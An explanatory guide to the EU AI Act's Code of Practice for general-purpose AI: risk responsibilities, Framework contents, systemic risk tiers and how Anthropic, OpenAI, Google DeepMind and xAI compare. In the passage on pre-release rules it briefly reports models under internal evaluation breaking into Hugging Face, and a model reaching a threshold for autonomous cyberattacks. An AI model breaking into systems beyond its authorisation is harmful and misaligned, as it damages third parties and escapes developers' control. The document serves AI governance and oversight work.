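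A company that refuses to sign the Code must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and is expected to explain how they meet the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code.

In such an analysis, the lawyers might write that the company has no document called a Model Report, but that its published technical report and an internal memo together contain the same information, with the test results in the report and the reasons for release in the memo. If the memo doesn't explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, the company has to fill that gap or argue that Article 55 doesn't require the explanation. Where the Code sets a deadline in days and the Act only requires action without undue delay, the company may take longer than the Code allows, but it has to be able to defend every delay.

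A company that rejects the Code may still end up measuring itself against it line by line. The AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent on 24 August 2026, also suggest this. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, infers from them that the office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If Mätzler is right, the office expects more than the law requires. The Act requires a non-signatory to comply with Articles 53 and 55, and a company in Meta's position could reasonably argue that some measures in the chapters go beyond those articles.

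Releasing a model openly would not exempt Meta from these obligations. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the Act's open-source exemption does not cover frontier models. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it would not say whether it would publish the weights, the parameters needed to run the model.

The Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, and for access to evaluate their models, throughout a model's life. It presents this as a consequence of knowing less about them, not as a punishment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, for more details of recent safety incidents. After an incident, a company's conduct may well matter more than whether it signed.

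Signing the whole Code seems easier for a frontier developer that already has a safety policy. The developer would have to do most of the work anyway, and the Code settles many questions of method that it would otherwise have to argue about. Refusing makes more sense for a company that objects to particular measures strongly enough to defend its own alternatives, perhaps eventually in court.

### The Signatory Taskforce

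Signatories can also meet regularly with their regulator, the AI Office, through the Signatory Taskforce. The AI Office chairs the Taskforce, which aims to make companies apply the Code consistently. Membership is optional, and most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. A document called the Vademecum sets out the Taskforce's rules of procedure and lists its members.

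CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the meeting of 17 July 2026, two weeks before enforcement began. The AI Office presented ways to spot risks after a model's release using data on how people use it. It also discussed the copyright measure on web crawlers. That measure requires signatories to enable rightsholders to find out which crawlers the signatories use for training and how those crawlers treat robots.txt, the file that specifies which parts of a website crawlers should not access.

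The most consequential item was probably the "marginal-risk" clause, which some developers include in their safety policies. It applies when a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system and the developer considers pressing ahead with its own capabilities in response. The reasoning is that one more dangerous model adds little risk when a similar one is already available. The AI Office held that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

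Taskforce members learn early how the AI Office interprets the Code's vaguer terms, which is useful before writing a Framework, and they can argue for a different interpretation. The obvious risk is that these companies help decide, in meetings closed to the public, what the AI Office will require of them.

### The dispute over the drafting

Critics had already raised that concern about how the Code was written. In spring 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track corporate lobbying, concluded in an investigation that large technology companies had heavily influenced the weakening of the Code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, from the Future of Life Institute, summarises their case. The drafting process included separate workshops for model providers, and nearly half of the organisations invited to them were US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon,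 OpenAI and Anthropic. Some 350 organisations from civil society, academia and European business had more restricted participation and learned little about the workshops. The two groups also accused the US companies of coordinating their message that the Code was regulatory overreach and would stifle innovation.

Google complained that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. The Commission answered that all of the roughly 1,000 participants had equal opportunities to engage.

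The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter don't seem to have answered the charge directly. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published before the investigation, describes how the AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including an absence of financial interests, and mentions three rounds of feedback from hundreds of participants. When the final text appeared in July 2025, the safety chapter's chairs wrote that it had required "difficult trade-offs and dealing with challenging legal constraints" and called it the best framework of its kind in the world, but did not mention lobbying.

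The investigation provides good evidence that the companies had better access, but it is harder to show how that access affected the Code. That would require comparing successive drafts and separating the changes companies asked for from those the chairs made for other reasons, such as the limits of what the Act allows. The investigation also predates the final text by more than two months. The share of US companies in the provider workshops is weak evidence by itself, since many of the leading developers are American.

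The Commission had its own reason to listen to developers, because a voluntary code that none of them signed would have been nearly useless. An AI Office official said that spring that it was important for companies to sign, but could not predict whether they would. The need for signatures gave every large developer some bargaining power, though Meta's refusal suggests that the final text still contained more than Meta was willing to accept. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act's reliance on codes and standards, which leave providers a lot of discretion and give industry a part in writing the rules, could dilute the constraints on AI agents.

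## Who inside the company answers for systemic risk?

Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (drafting led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter to define who is responsible for systemic risk (Measure 8.1), give those people adequate resources (Measure 8.2) and promote a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). Each company must also describe the division of responsibilities in its Framework.

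Measure 8.1 leaves much unspecified. More than a year after the Code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the commitment. The report focuses on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and gives providers a detailed checklist.

### Four responsibilities, five levels

Measure 8.1 lists four responsibilities:

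- *Oversight* means supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk.
- *Ownership* means managing the risks themselves, running the processes for assessing and reducing them, and managing the response to serious incidents.
- *Support and monitoring* means helping with those processes and checking how well they work.
- *Assurance* means giving the board, or another independent body, an opinion on whether the processes are adequate.

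The company divides responsibilities for systemic risk across five levels: the board in its supervisory role, the executives, the operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an audit department, and external assurance providers such as outside auditors. It includes assurance providers only "if available", and can adapt the division to its own structure.

The Code also describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. A board committee or an independent council oversees how the company manages systemic risk. The executives who run research or product are responsible for the risk, and they assign parts of it to the managers below them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work, including by conducting the risk assessments. This person must not also be responsible for business activities that may produce systemic risk. A head of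 internal audit, or someone equivalent, provides assurance that the risk is managed adequately, with outside help where appropriate.

A company may organise itself differently, but it must then show that its arrangement satisfies the measure. The presumption covers only Measure 8.1, not conformity with the Act.

The people who decide what to train, which tools to connect to the model and when to launch are given ownership of the risk because they can reduce it most directly. If a separate safety department owned it, the head of research could treat it as someone else's problem. But the risk owners are also the people who most want to release the model. Because of this conflict of interest, the Code calls for an executive without such duties to do the assessment. Banks have long divided risk work in much the same way, under the name "three lines of defence", and according to the European Commission's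 report, the measures reflect best practices from other safety-critical industries.

### A worked example

Larkfield is a hypothetical developer in Toronto with 1,500 staff. It has signed the Code's safety chapter and wants to use the arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient.

| Responsibility | Who holds it at Larkfield | What they do before a release |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board's risk committee, made up of three non-executive directors | Question the executives about the risk process and its results |
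| Ownership | The Head of Research and the Head of Product, with managers under them for training, the chatbot and the coding agent | Choose the safeguards, pay for them and put them in place |
| Support and monitoring | The Vice President for the Safety and Security Framework | Runs the risk assessment and challenges the owners' conclusions |
| Assurance | The Head of Internal Audit, with an outside audit firm | Checks a sample of assessments and reports to the risk committee |

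Larkfield's chief executive wants to save on senior posts and suggests combining some of them:

| Proposed combination | Does it fit the presumed arrangement? |
|---|---|
| The Head of Research also supports and monitors | No, the independence rule expressly forbids it |
| The chief executive also supports and monitors | No, because a chief executive is responsible for research and product too |
| The chief executive alone carries out the board's oversight | No, because oversight belongs to the board's supervisory side or an independent body |
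| The Vice President also heads internal audit | The rule doesn't mention it, but the Vice President would be auditing their own assessments |
| The General Counsel also supports and monitors | Yes on the wording, because legal work doesn't create systemic risk, but a lawyer may not be able to judge the tests |

The independence rule covers an executive's duties, but not their pay or line manager. Larkfield could therefore have its Vice President report to the Head of Product and earn a bonus based on sales, and still comply with the letter of the rule. The measure on risk culture mentions incentives and independence, but only as examples of a healthy culture.

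Commitment 8 also doesn't settle who can stop a release. Suppose the Vice President's team finds that a new model can break into well-defended networks, while the Head of Product is confident the filters will prevent misuse. Larkfield may release the model only if the risk is acceptable, but the four responsibilities don't determine whose judgement prevails. Larkfield would do well to settle this in its Framework before anyone is under pressure to meet a launch date, for example by letting the Vice President hold a release until the risk committee has decided.

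METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that tests frontier models, is more specific about one such decision, whether to use a model internally if it could greatly speed up AI research. The developer needs a written argument that internal use is safe, and both a governance board and a third party should approve that argument first.

### Lighter rules for small firms

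Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", can satisfy the presumption with a simpler structure, though the requirements for risk ownership are the same. A single director can take primary responsibility for oversight. At least one executive must be responsible for support and monitoring, but the Code doesn't repeat the ban on business duties for that person. In place of an internal audit function, the board periodically reviews the risk processes, for instance by approving the regular assessment of the Framework.

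A few small firms might be able to afford to train a model above the systemic-risk threshold. The EU usually defines a small or medium-sized enterprise as one with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A start-up with 200 staff, little revenue and a billion euros from investors could qualify, and its head of research could then also monitor the risks of that research. Staff size is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. The AI Office could still object, because the presumption holds only if the arrangement is appropriate for the systemic risks of the company's models.

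### Where the lawyers and compliance officers fit

Measure 8.1's example job titles include a chief risk officer and a head of internal audit, but not a general counsel or compliance officer. The compliance function fits best alongside support and monitoring, since it too checks other people's work. At Larkfield, a compliance officer could keep the list of who holds which responsibility, check that the risk committee received the test results before it met, record the main decisions and deal with the AI Office. The officer could report to the General Counsel or to the Vice President.

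The compliance officer should not decide whether the tests were good enough, which systemic risk tier the model has reached or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These judgements need technical knowledge. Lawyers also learn to write documents that are easy to defend, but the executives deciding on a release need to hear about doubts that may look bad in an investigation. If a tester writes that a filter "probably fails against a patient attacker", the compliance officer can ask for the evidence but shouldn't tone down the sentence.

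The two functions do overlap at OpenAI. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, legal and compliance reviews make sure that the risk management functions follow the framework. But the Legal function also oversees updates to the framework and decides which ones are needed to keep it state of the art and adequate. When Legal carries out its regular assessment of the framework, it considers factors such as changes in model capabilities and new ways of reducing risk. Whether a safeguard is still state of the art is a technical question, but Legal works with "relevant internal stakeholders", so technical staff may well answer it in practice. The framework mentions OpenAI's Chief Compliance Officer only as one of several people who can propose updates.

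### Staff, money, information and chips

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee how it allocates resources to the people responsible for systemic risk. The measure lists staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. It sets no minimum amounts, but the resources must be appropriate for the risks.

Independent oversight of systemic risk requires computing power, which is easy to overlook. To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers may have to run it repeatedly as an agent for many hours, on chips that the research department wants for its next training run. If Larkfield's Head of Research allocates the chips, a risk owner controls how much testing the independent executive can do. When the board approves the training plan, it could prevent this by having the company reserve chips for evaluations. The Vice President also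 needs the raw test logs and the failed experiments, because a summary written by the product team may leave out the worst results.

Companies publish little about the resources they give the people responsible for systemic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, includes a criterion on whether the company has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources. A policy can promise such resources, but outsiders would need budgets and staff numbers to check the promise. One of the few available figures comes from the Chinese developer Z.ai, whose safety teams the Future of Life Institute put at 20 to 30 full-time technical staff.

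### Risk culture and whistleblowers

Measure 8.3 asks signatories to make sure that the people responsible for systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. As this is hard to verify, the Code lists examples of what a healthy culture looks like:

- leaders explain the Framework to staff;
- staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risk are independent enough to be unbiased;
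- anonymous surveys find that staff understand the Framework and feel comfortable raising concerns;
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports;
- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year;
- the company does not retaliate against people who disclose information about systemic risks.

A company could meet several of the seven without having a healthy culture, and could probably have one without meeting them all. It is much easier to prove that the company sends an annual email about its whistleblower policy than to establish whether an engineer can tell the Head of Research that a launch is premature and still get promoted. The survey is probably the most useful of the seven for an outside supervisor, because its results come from staff rather than management.

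Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. The Code's example of whistleblower protection covers information about systemic risks that a person reasonably believes to be true, even if nobody has broken the law. But the Code is voluntary, and a worker who loses their job cannot rely on it in court as they could on a statute.

Many safety researchers at American developers work in California, and it is unclear how much the EU directive would help them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, may matter more to them because it includes whistleblower protections, which were part of why Anthropic endorsed it. Workers can also report directly to the EU's AI Office through its whistleblower tool.

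Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

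### The representative in the EU

Larkfield is based outside the EU, so Article 54 of the AI Act requires it to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places its model on the market there. The duty comes from the Act, so it also binds companies that haven't signed the Code. The Act's open-source exemption also covers this duty, but only for models without systemic risk.

The representative can be an outside firm, such as the one Mätzler founded, and works under a written mandate with four tasks:

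1. Verify that the provider has written the technical documentation and fulfilled its duties under Article 53 and, where it applies, Article 55.
2. Keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, along with the provider's contact details.
3. Give the AI Office the information it needs to check compliance, if it makes a reasoned request.
4. Cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the model.

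The AI Office can address the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking its obligations, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why, even if it is a firm the provider pays to handle its correspondence.

A representative is probably a weak check on systemic risk. It can see that Larkfield has a Model Report, but it's unlikely to employ anyone who can tell whether a cyberattack test was too easy. It also holds none of the four responsibilities in Measure 8.1, and Larkfield can't satisfy that measure by hiring a representative.

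OpenAI has instead made an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU. Because that company is based in the EU, Article 54 doesn't require it to appoint a representative.

### What the developers publish about themselves

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared developers' public safety policies with the Code, providing a baseline from before enforcement began. Its findings for four signatories of the safety chapter are below.

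| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold | Not explicitly defined |
| Who advises and challenges | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group | The AGI Safety Council | No body, but individual "risk owners" |
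| Audit | Audits of the security programme | Independent audits of security controls | An example of a possible safeguard | None mentioned |
| Who oversees | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The internal councils | None identified |

The comparison also covered Meta, which said a leadership team approves or halts releases but did not make clear who is on it. The comparison did not include Microsoft or Mistral.

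All four companies were weakest on assurance. Under the Code, someone should tell the board whether the whole process for managing systemic risk is adequate, but the audits at Anthropic and OpenAI mainly covered protection against theft and intrusion. A company could pass such an audit and still use tests that miss a dangerous capability.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic has since changed its policy. Under version 3.0, in force from February 2026, internal experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models, and separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that appoints some of its directors.

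According to the Institute, decisions under the 2025 version went to the board and the Trust before Anthropic moved forward. Version 3.0 requires only that they receive the decision promptly after the chief executive and the officer have approved the report. For ordinary decisions this looks like a step back, since a board that learns of a decision afterwards can't easily change it. But the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument, which is that competitors' models already create much of the danger.

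Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer doesn't match any single role in the Code. The officer approves releases, as an owner of the risk might, but also oversees how the company carries out the policy, which is closer to monitoring. The officer's other duties determine whether the post meets the independence rule. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. A person who directs research could not be the independent executive in the presumed arrangement, so Anthropic would have to assign support and monitoring to someone else or justify a different structure.

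Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not assess whether its decisions were sound. For some reports on its most capable models, the policy also requires an outside reviewer to examine the reasoning, which is closer to what the Code means by assurance.

The Trust might count as an independent oversight body, and Anthropic describes it as one. Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's filing for its share sale and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, and that the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Recent appointments fit that description. The Trust's newest member was Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and it put Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, on the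 board. According to Anthropic, Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. That experience is useful for supervising a safety process, but it doesn't replace advice from people who understand the models.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, accepts that the filing shows who can pause a release, and urges investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. A board can prepare for this by deciding in advance how delaying a release for safety reasons will affect executives' bonuses.

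#### OpenAI

In a summary of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described its Safety Advisory Group as having members from across the company who evaluate risks and safeguards and make recommendations to leadership. Leadership can reject the advice, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse leadership's decision, as the Future of Life Institute noted. The Code doesn't require boards to have this explicit power.

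OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with legal requirements. Its earlier Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. The new framework adds oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes" by the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited. Material changes to the framework go to both that board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

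As the provider, the Irish company could in principle refuse to place a model on the EU market. But its board oversees work done largely in the United States, and the board would need the test results and people able to interpret them to object to a release. The public framework doesn't identify the Irish directors or explain what information they receive. It also doesn't state which executives own the risk, who handles support and monitoring, or who provides assurance. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on how OpenAI makes deployment decisions.

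#### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's councils, as the Future of Life Institute described them, could advise and challenge the people who build the models. Their membership determines whether they could also provide the oversight described in the Code, which should come from a committee on the board's supervisory side or a suitably independent body. The Institute based its description on version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's policy, although it listed version 3.0 as current.

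xAI was furthest from the Code's arrangement. It published its policy on 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after announcing that it would sign the safety chapter. The policy assigned risks to named owners, which covers part of one responsibility, but the Institute found no body for oversight, no independent monitor and no audit. It also allowed that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified, without making clear who would weigh them. xAI may since have given the AI Office a more complete Framework. If it hasn't, it would struggle to show that it complies with Commitment 8.

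### What outsiders cannot see

The AI Office receives each signatory's full Framework, including the division of responsibilities, while the public gets at most a summary. OpenAI's public framework is a summary, so the roles missing from it may well appear in the full version.

Even the full version describes how a company is supposed to make decisions. It may not include how often OpenAI's leadership has rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice, whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has ever blocked a release, or how many chips the testers received in the week before a launch. An outsider comparing two companies may therefore favour the one with the better document.

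Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office cannot see some of the choices developers make. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose these choices as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

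Her criticism is right about the public but too strong about the AI Office. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" they make in assessing and reducing systemic risk, and to give this information to the AI Office on request. What the AI Office can learn depends largely on what a company regards as a key decision. If Larkfield's testers stopped after two weeks because the launch date had arrived, and nobody thought of that as a decision, the AI Office would find no record of it.

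## How does a voluntary safety policy become the Framework that the Code requires?

AI companies wrote safety policies for their strongest models before any law required them, and a company that ignored its own policy risked little more than bad press. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first to September 2023 and counts twelve companies that had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. In most of these policies, the company names a dangerous level of capability and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches it.

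A signatory can reuse much of its old policy's text in its Framework, but the Code determines which parts the Framework must have, and the AI Office can check whether the signatory follows it.

### What goes into the document

Commitment 1 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires the Framework to cover:

- the points in training and use at which the company will run quick tests, and the reasons for choosing them;
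- how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, including its systemic risk tiers;
- the safeguards it will need at each tier;
- when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead, and by what process;
- who is responsible for systemic risk;
- how it will update the Framework.

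The rest can describe at a high level how the company assesses and reduces risk. But the whole Framework must be "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, so copying a typical competitor's policy isn't enough.

The quick tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's full standards for evaluations. They help the company notice when a model has changed enough to need a closer look. The company must also complete a full assessment before it places the model on the market.

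### The rule for going ahead

Commitment 4 contains the decision rule. For each systemic risk, the company defines tiers that describe what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A company may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a particular risk, but not for the four risks the Code lists (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation).

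When a model reaches a tier, the company must apply the safeguards for that tier. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for cyberattacks. At Tier 1, a model offers about as much help as public resources, or assists with attacks that use known methods. At Tier 2, it removes the bottlenecks that keep small organisations from attacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. At Tier 3, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general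 goal.

Whether these tiers are measurable is debatable. OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a tier, but its public document doesn't include them. OpenAI then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. A sample tier in METR's template is easier to check. A model reaches it when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. But success in such exercises may not predict success against a real company's network.

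The company must also include a safety margin to allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, later improvements, and safeguards that fail. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from Toronto, adopts METR's tier, and its new model solves 38% of the eight-hour challenges, which is too few to reach the tier. But Larkfield's testers had only two weeks, and customers will connect the model to better tools. If Larkfield has decided in advance to treat any score above 35% as reaching the tier, it must apply the tier's safeguards.

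OpenAI applied such a margin when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

OpenAI may now have trouble meeting the Code's requirement for a tier that its models have not yet reached. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Astra, then an upcoming OpenAI model, had hit a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. The document OpenAI published in May has no cyber tier above Tier 3, which closely resembles "Critical", the top level in the Preparedness Framework. Unless OpenAI has since added a higher cyber tier, Astra has none left to reach. In METR's template, a company whose models have already reached the sample tier for biological weapons likewise needs a second one.

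#### Does the rule apply before release?

Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as release, so it can require a company to stop work on an unreleased model. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. Critics thought it should have acted earlier. After models under internal evaluation broke into the platform Hugging Face in July, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said he believed the model involved already met the Critical definition in OpenAI's policy, which requires safeguards before development of such a model continues (Fortune, 2026).

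Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats development more leniently. When a model's capabilities reach a dangerous level for misuse, Google must reduce the risk of harm to an acceptable level only for external releases. It can keep developing the model or use it internally as long as the weights are adequately protected. This can satisfy the Code if theft is the main danger before release, but the July break-in is a reason to doubt that theft is the main danger. For models that could speed up AI research, Google also requires deployment safeguards for high-risk internal use.

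Google's document also lists the marginal-risk argument, based on what other public models can already do, as an ordinary consideration. Three months after Google published the document, the AI Office held that companies should use that argument only in exceptional circumstances, so Google may have to revise or defend the passage.

### Forecasting the next tier

For every risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company can draw on surveys or forecasts made with other developers. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Larkfield might estimate a 50% chance of passing its current cyber tier by next June and a 90% chance by the end of next year, assuming it doubles its training compute on schedule.

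A forecast is useful because safeguards can take months to build. Fortune reported that OpenAI needed "substantial engineering work" to strengthen security for evaluating and training its models. A company that expects to reach a tier in June can start building the safeguards in January and may avoid a pause. The forecast also gives the AI Office advance notice of which dangers to prepare for.

OpenAI's public framework contains no forecasts, though the full version for the AI Office should include them. The Code treats information about future developments as subject to change, so a company has little reason to fear being wrong. But it has a reason to predict late dates, because an early date invites questions about why the safeguards aren't ready. The AI Office could compare past forecasts with what happened and ask companies whose predicted dates are always too late to explain their method.

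### Safeguards and the Security Goal

The safety measures in Commitment 5 have to withstand attacks such as rewording a forbidden request or retraining the model. Besides training the model to refuse forbidden requests, a company can filter the training data, monitor the model's inputs and outputs, or give users access in stages.

Companies must also consider how they release the model. A filter on Larkfield's servers can block a request for help with an attack, but it's useless once anyone can download the model and run it without the filter. Larkfield may therefore accept a risk for a paid service but not for an open release of the same model.

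Commitment 6 concerns theft and unauthorised access. The company writes a *Security Goal* that specifies which attackers it intends to guard against, including outsiders not backed by a state and its own staff, and takes the measures needed to meet it. The Code lists specific measures, but a company may replace one with an alternative that achieves the same objective. These duties last until the company publishes or securely deletes the model's parameters. They don't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little. As open models improve, more models will qualify for this exemption.

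Google's framework offers an example of such a goal. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, Google now aims for "Security Level 2+" against misuse. This is the second of the security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, plus protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers not backed by a state. The additions include background checks and simulations of attacks by well-funded adversaries. METR's sample tiers require RAND's third level before a company develops a model with the relevant capabilities. OpenAI's public framework describes encryption, access controls and staff screening, but the only attackers it identifies are insiders.

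### METR's template, part by part

The November 2025 version of METR's template marks whether each passage comes from the Code, California's SB 53 or neither, so a company can see which promises the law requires.

| The Code requires | METR's template provides | The company must add |
|---|---|---|
| Points for quick tests (1.1) | Tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each stage of post-training, and before the model gets new tools or more users | Its reasons for choosing these points |
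| Measurable tiers (4.1) | Sample tiers for hacking, chemical and biological weapons, AI research and sabotage | A tier for manipulation, and higher tiers where its models have already reached the samples |
| Safeguards at each tier (1.1 and 5.1) | For hacking: identity checks, monitoring, refusal training and filters before external release | Evidence that they are sufficient |
| A Security Goal (6.1) | RAND's third level, meant to stop most malicious attackers | The attackers it expects |
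| Forecasts (1.1) | A section on timelines to higher tiers | Its own dates and assumptions |
| Responsibilities (1.1 and 8.1) | Sections on roles, resources and risk culture | The people who hold each role |
| A regular review (1.3) | Triggers and contents for the review, and a changelog | The findings |

"Effective compute" is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. A model reaches the template's tier for AI research if it either completes, with 50% reliability, machine learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or makes researchers more than twice as fast. A model like Astra probably meets at least the first condition, so a company that uses the template now would need a higher tier.

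METR says it does not consider the template state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company that adopted the template unchanged would therefore fall short of Commitment 1. But it is a useful list of the decisions a company has to make, and it also shows where the science is weak. METR's August 2025 version left the tier for manipulation blank, and OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and publishes no tier for it. The Code still requires a tier, and Google has defined a critical level for manipulation.

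### Reviewing the Framework

A signatory must assess its Framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reason to believe that the Framework is no longer adequate or that the company isn't following it, for example after a serious incident or near miss. The assessment covers two issues:

- *Adequacy* is whether the Framework suits the risks of the company's models, both now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months.
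- *Adherence* is whether the company did what it had promised. It has to list each departure since the last assessment, give the reason, and plan a remedy if the problem could recur.

Larkfield could pass on one and fail on the other. Suppose its Framework requires a quick hacking test at every doubling of compute. If the team skips a test because the chips are busy, Larkfield has an adherence problem, even if the model turns out to be harmless. If the team runs every test but the new model solves every challenge in them, Larkfield has followed its Framework but still can't tell how dangerous the model is, so it needs harder tests.

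Adherence is easier to check than adequacy because the check is mostly a comparison of promises with records. A company under time pressure may therefore assess adherence thoroughly and cover adequacy in a paragraph. Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access to the Framework and its updates but doesn't mention the assessment, so the Commission would have to request it.

### OpenAI's two documents, or three

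OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023. The company's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to "specific regulatory obligations".

In California, the newer document is the framework that SB 53 requires. In the EU, it is only the public summary of a fuller Framework, so OpenAI has three documents:

| Document | Who can read it | Its role |
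|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | Everyone | OpenAI's own policy, which may go beyond the law and use different definitions of risk |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Everyone | The framework under California law, and the public summary for the EU |
| Full Safety and Security Framework | OpenAI and the AI Office | The Framework under the Code |

The public summary lacks the forecasts, the manipulation tier, and a list of safeguards for each tier, all of which the Code requires in the full version. Outsiders can't tell whether the full version includes them.

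### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The company said this document would be its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The policy sets out what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

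The announcement doesn't name the EU Code, but the compliance framework very probably serves it too. The GovAI commentator describes both companies' new documents as intended for SB 53 and the EU rules. The list of risks also suggests this. Anthropic's December announcement listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, its summary of the same framework also included harmful manipulation, which is on the Code's list but isn't among SB 53's catastrophic risks. As with OpenAI, the AI Office may hold a fuller version of the framework.

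The compliance framework is stricter than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in the range of risks it covers. The voluntary policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and manipulation. A Claude model that became much better at hacking could therefore reach a new tier in the compliance framework without crossing any threshold in the voluntary policy.

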